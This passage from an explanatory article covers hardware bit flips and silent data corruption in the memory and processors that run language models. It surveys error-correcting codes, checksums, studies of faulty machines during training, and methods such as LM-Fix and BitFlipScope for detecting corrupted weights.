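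About 90% of the corrupted bits went from 1 to 0. The scan mostly alternated between filling the memory with zeros and with ones, so unbiased errors would have split evenly. In 16-bit models, the dangerous flip goes the other way, turning the top exponent bit from 0 to 1. If other memory shares this bias, experiments that flip bits at random overstate the danger to 16-bit weights about fivefold. The cluster used low-power memory of a kind found in small devices, so the memory in data-centre GPUs may not have the same bias.

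GPU memory uses stacked chips, which make it faster but less reliable. Ko and colleagues compare a Huawei study, in which 15,000 AI accelerators averaged 35 errors per device per month, with ByteDance's servers, whose conventional memory averaged 0.07. The comparison is rough because the two fleets did different work, and the same defect can cause errors more often in faster memory.

### How error-correcting memory works

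Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check bits with each word of data. A small example has seven bits, numbered 1 to 7, of which bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

- Check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If bit 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 = 5 gives the position of the error, so the hardware flips that bit back. An eighth bit, which makes the number of ones in the whole word even, lets the hardware detect two flips. After two flips, the smaller checks fail but the overall count is still even, so the hardware can detect the error but can't locate the flipped bits. Three flips can look the same as one, in which case the hardware may wrongly flip a fourth bit and report nothing.

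Server memory typically applies the same principle to 64 data bits with 8 check bits. Independent flips almost never cause an error that this code can't correct. If each bit has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping between hardware checks, the chance of two flips in one 72-bit word is about 2,556 × 10⁻²². A 16-gigabyte model fills 2 billion such words, so the chance of a double flip anywhere in it is about one in two billion.

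In the unprotected cluster, 85 errors corrupted more than one bit of a word. Standard error correction would have detected the 76 that flipped two bits, but the other nine, about one in 6,000 of all errors, could have passed unnoticed.

In recent GPU memory, a single broken component can corrupt 32 bits at once, more than the chip's built-in error correction can repair. Ko and colleagues report that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 405B 72 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or once every 18 hours. For a single GPU, that is one interruption in about 34 years of continuous use. The hardware detected these errors and the job stopped, so they were not silent.

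NVIDIA says its recent GPUs can also confine an error to the affected program and replace a faulty row of memory with a spare. But *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports ten double-bit errors and five failed row replacements among the H100 GPUs of Delta, a research system.

Stronger codes can reduce the remaining risk. Sullivan and colleagues designed codes around the patterns of multi-bit errors they had seen, and cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the standard code. Because models tolerate small errors, Ko and colleagues' method, RangeGuard, uses the check bits to protect only the approximate size of each number. If a flip moves a weight into the wrong size range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the right one. With this protection, Llama-3.2-1B worked normally up to an error rate of 10⁻⁶ and lost a little accuracy at 10⁻⁵. RangeGuard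 uses no more check bits than GPU memory already has.

### Checksums for stored files

A checksum is a short value computed from all the bytes of a file. The simplest kind adds up the bytes and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. One flipped bit changes the sum by a power of two from 1 to 128, which is never a multiple of 256, so the remainder always changes. Two flips can cancel, for example when one adds 4 and the other subtracts 4.

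A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit value from every bit of the file, and any change to the file produces an unrelated value. The chance that an accidentally damaged file still matches the original hash is about one in 10⁷⁷. Comparing hashes therefore detects a flip in the last fraction bit of one weight as reliably as a flip in an exponent bit, whereas a benchmark would miss most single flips.

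Checksum verification depends on the reference value. If a bit flips in the reference, the check raises a false alarm, which is inconvenient but safe. If someone computes the reference from a file that is already damaged, the damaged file will pass every time. This can happen when an engineer rounds a corrupted model to 4 bits and publishes the copy with its own valid checksum.

A checksum match on disk does not verify the copy in memory. Programs often convert the weights to another format or split them across several GPUs when loading them, so the bytes in memory no longer correspond to those in the file. A separate checksum for each loaded matrix can solve this, but the software has to compute it right after loading and recheck it while the model runs.

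### Processors that return wrong results

Silent data corruption happens when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch this, because the result is already wrong when it is stored. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) described a defective processor that made rows disappear from a database, and warned that such faults can take months to trace. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of Google's processors made intermittent errors that manufacturing tests had missed. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* describes one core that encrypted data so that only the same core could decrypt it, and quotes Google's rough estimate of a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

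Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by particles, and attributes the higher rate to the growing density of AI chips. It gives no time period. At that rate, about 16 of the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3 would be faulty. Meta attributed six interruptions of that run to silent corruption, which is the same order of magnitude, but the count would not include corruption that nobody noticed. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. It kept spare machines to look for silent corruption and ran training deterministically, so that engineers could replay a suspicious step and compare the results (see *Silent data corruption*).

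#### Effects on training

A calculation error during training can permanently corrupt the weights, because training uses the result to update them. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied this on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests. They paired each with a healthy machine, ran the same Llama-style training on both, and checked whether the numbers matched exactly.

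The researchers compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block and found wrong values on 12 of the 15 machines. The share of wrong values ranged from almost none to 2.9%, and the errors came in bursts. Some were enormous, at worst trillions of times the correct size. Yet the error in the gradient, which sets the direction of each update, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length, and on 12 machines it stayed below 2%.

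During pre-training, the loss on faulty machines stayed close to normal while the weights gradually drifted away from those on the healthy machine. Fine-tuning also worked about as well on most faulty machines as on the healthy one, but on some the loss suddenly spiked, and in a few cases the spike ruined the weights completely. The drift fits the evidence that many different sets of weights work equally well, and the spikes show that errors can do serious harm even when they are small on average.

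Meta makes a similar distinction. Some faults produce an invalid number, which spreads from one GPU to the whole cluster and stops the run. Others produce plausible but wrong gradients, so training appears to continue but the model doesn't improve, and engineers may take weeks or months to notice.

A fault that causes a large jump in the loss may do no lasting harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) measured both the largest jump in the loss after a fault and the change remaining at the end of training. The effects of some faults faded, while other faults biased later updates and left permanent damage. Its protection method kept training on course even when faults were frequent enough to make an unprotected run diverge. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) took the simpler approach of recomputing the latest training step when its detector raised an alarm, and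 tested it on Llama-style models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

If a fault gets into the weights before the model is saved, the saved model will still have a valid checksum. Only a comparison with an earlier version or a test of the model's ability could reveal the fault.

#### Finding the faulty chip

Operators look for bad processors by running calculations with known answers. Meta runs a slower test during maintenance that covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and a faster one alongside normal work that covers the fleet in days. Meta reports that a third tool, which looks for suspicious patterns in program crashes, finds 41% more than the test-based methods. Testing can miss a defect that appears only with particular data, at a particular temperature or after months of wear.

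Another approach checks each matrix multiplication as it happens. Suppose a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The correct output is (17, 39), which adds up to 56. The matrix's columns add up to 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a flipped bit turns the 17 into 49, the output adds up to 88 instead of 56, which reveals the error. The check takes little extra computation because it adds only one row to the matrix.

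If the chip computes the column sums from weights that are already corrupted, the two totals will agree and the check will pass. Column sums saved from the clean model would catch damaged weights as well.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, adapted this method to language models by ignoring errors too small or too rare to matter. They simulated calculation errors in 8-bit versions of OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. Their circuit cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and added 1.42% to chip area and 1.79% to power. The down-projection was among the most vulnerable parts, as in the other fault experiments, and so was the matrix that combines the attention heads.

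Some hardware faults make the program crash instead of corrupting its answer. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into individual GPU instructions while models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters were running. They sorted the results into unchanged output, changed output and crashes. Experiments that only flip bits in weights miss the crashes, which are disruptive but easy to notice.

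### Checking a running model

In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) check a running model for corruption by feeding it a fixed prompt and comparing the numbers from its final layer with a stored reference. An intact model running deterministically gives exactly the same numbers every time, so any difference means something has changed. They tested this on ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model.

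| Length of test prompt | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The reported detection rate of over 94% for single flips is an average at 200 tokens, and five of the ten models were below it. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and did not measurably change perplexity. A likely reason they were missed is that when a product changes by a tiny amount, the sum it goes into can still round to the same 16-bit value. Longer prompts give each change more chances to survive rounding.

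When the check fails, LM-Fix clears the cache and tests again, because the error may not be in the weights. If the error persists, it compares each layer with that layer's reference, locates the faulty rows and columns, and reconstructs up to 50 weights per layer from spare data that takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues say the method covers errors in arithmetic as well as in memory, but it can detect only faults that are still present when the test prompt runs, so it would miss a one-off error during a user's answer. An exact comparison could also raise false alarms after a change of GPU or software, since different systems round differently.

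Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, object that a single fixed prompt may never activate some of the weights, and that an attacker could learn to avoid detection. Their method finds the damaged block. If a clean copy is available, it runs both models, looks for where their hidden states diverge, and compares checksums only for the matrices in that area. This avoids rereading the whole model, which can be slow. Karamat and colleagues also point out that saved copies may themselves be corrupted.

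When no clean copy of the weights is available, the method multiplies each block's contribution to the hidden state by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and records how much the loss changes. The loss should change unusually sharply for a corrupted block, because scaling the block also scales its error. Reducing that block's contribution can restore some of the lost performance. But healthy blocks also differ greatly in importance, as the experiments on removing layers showed, so the test could mistake a vital block for a damaged one.
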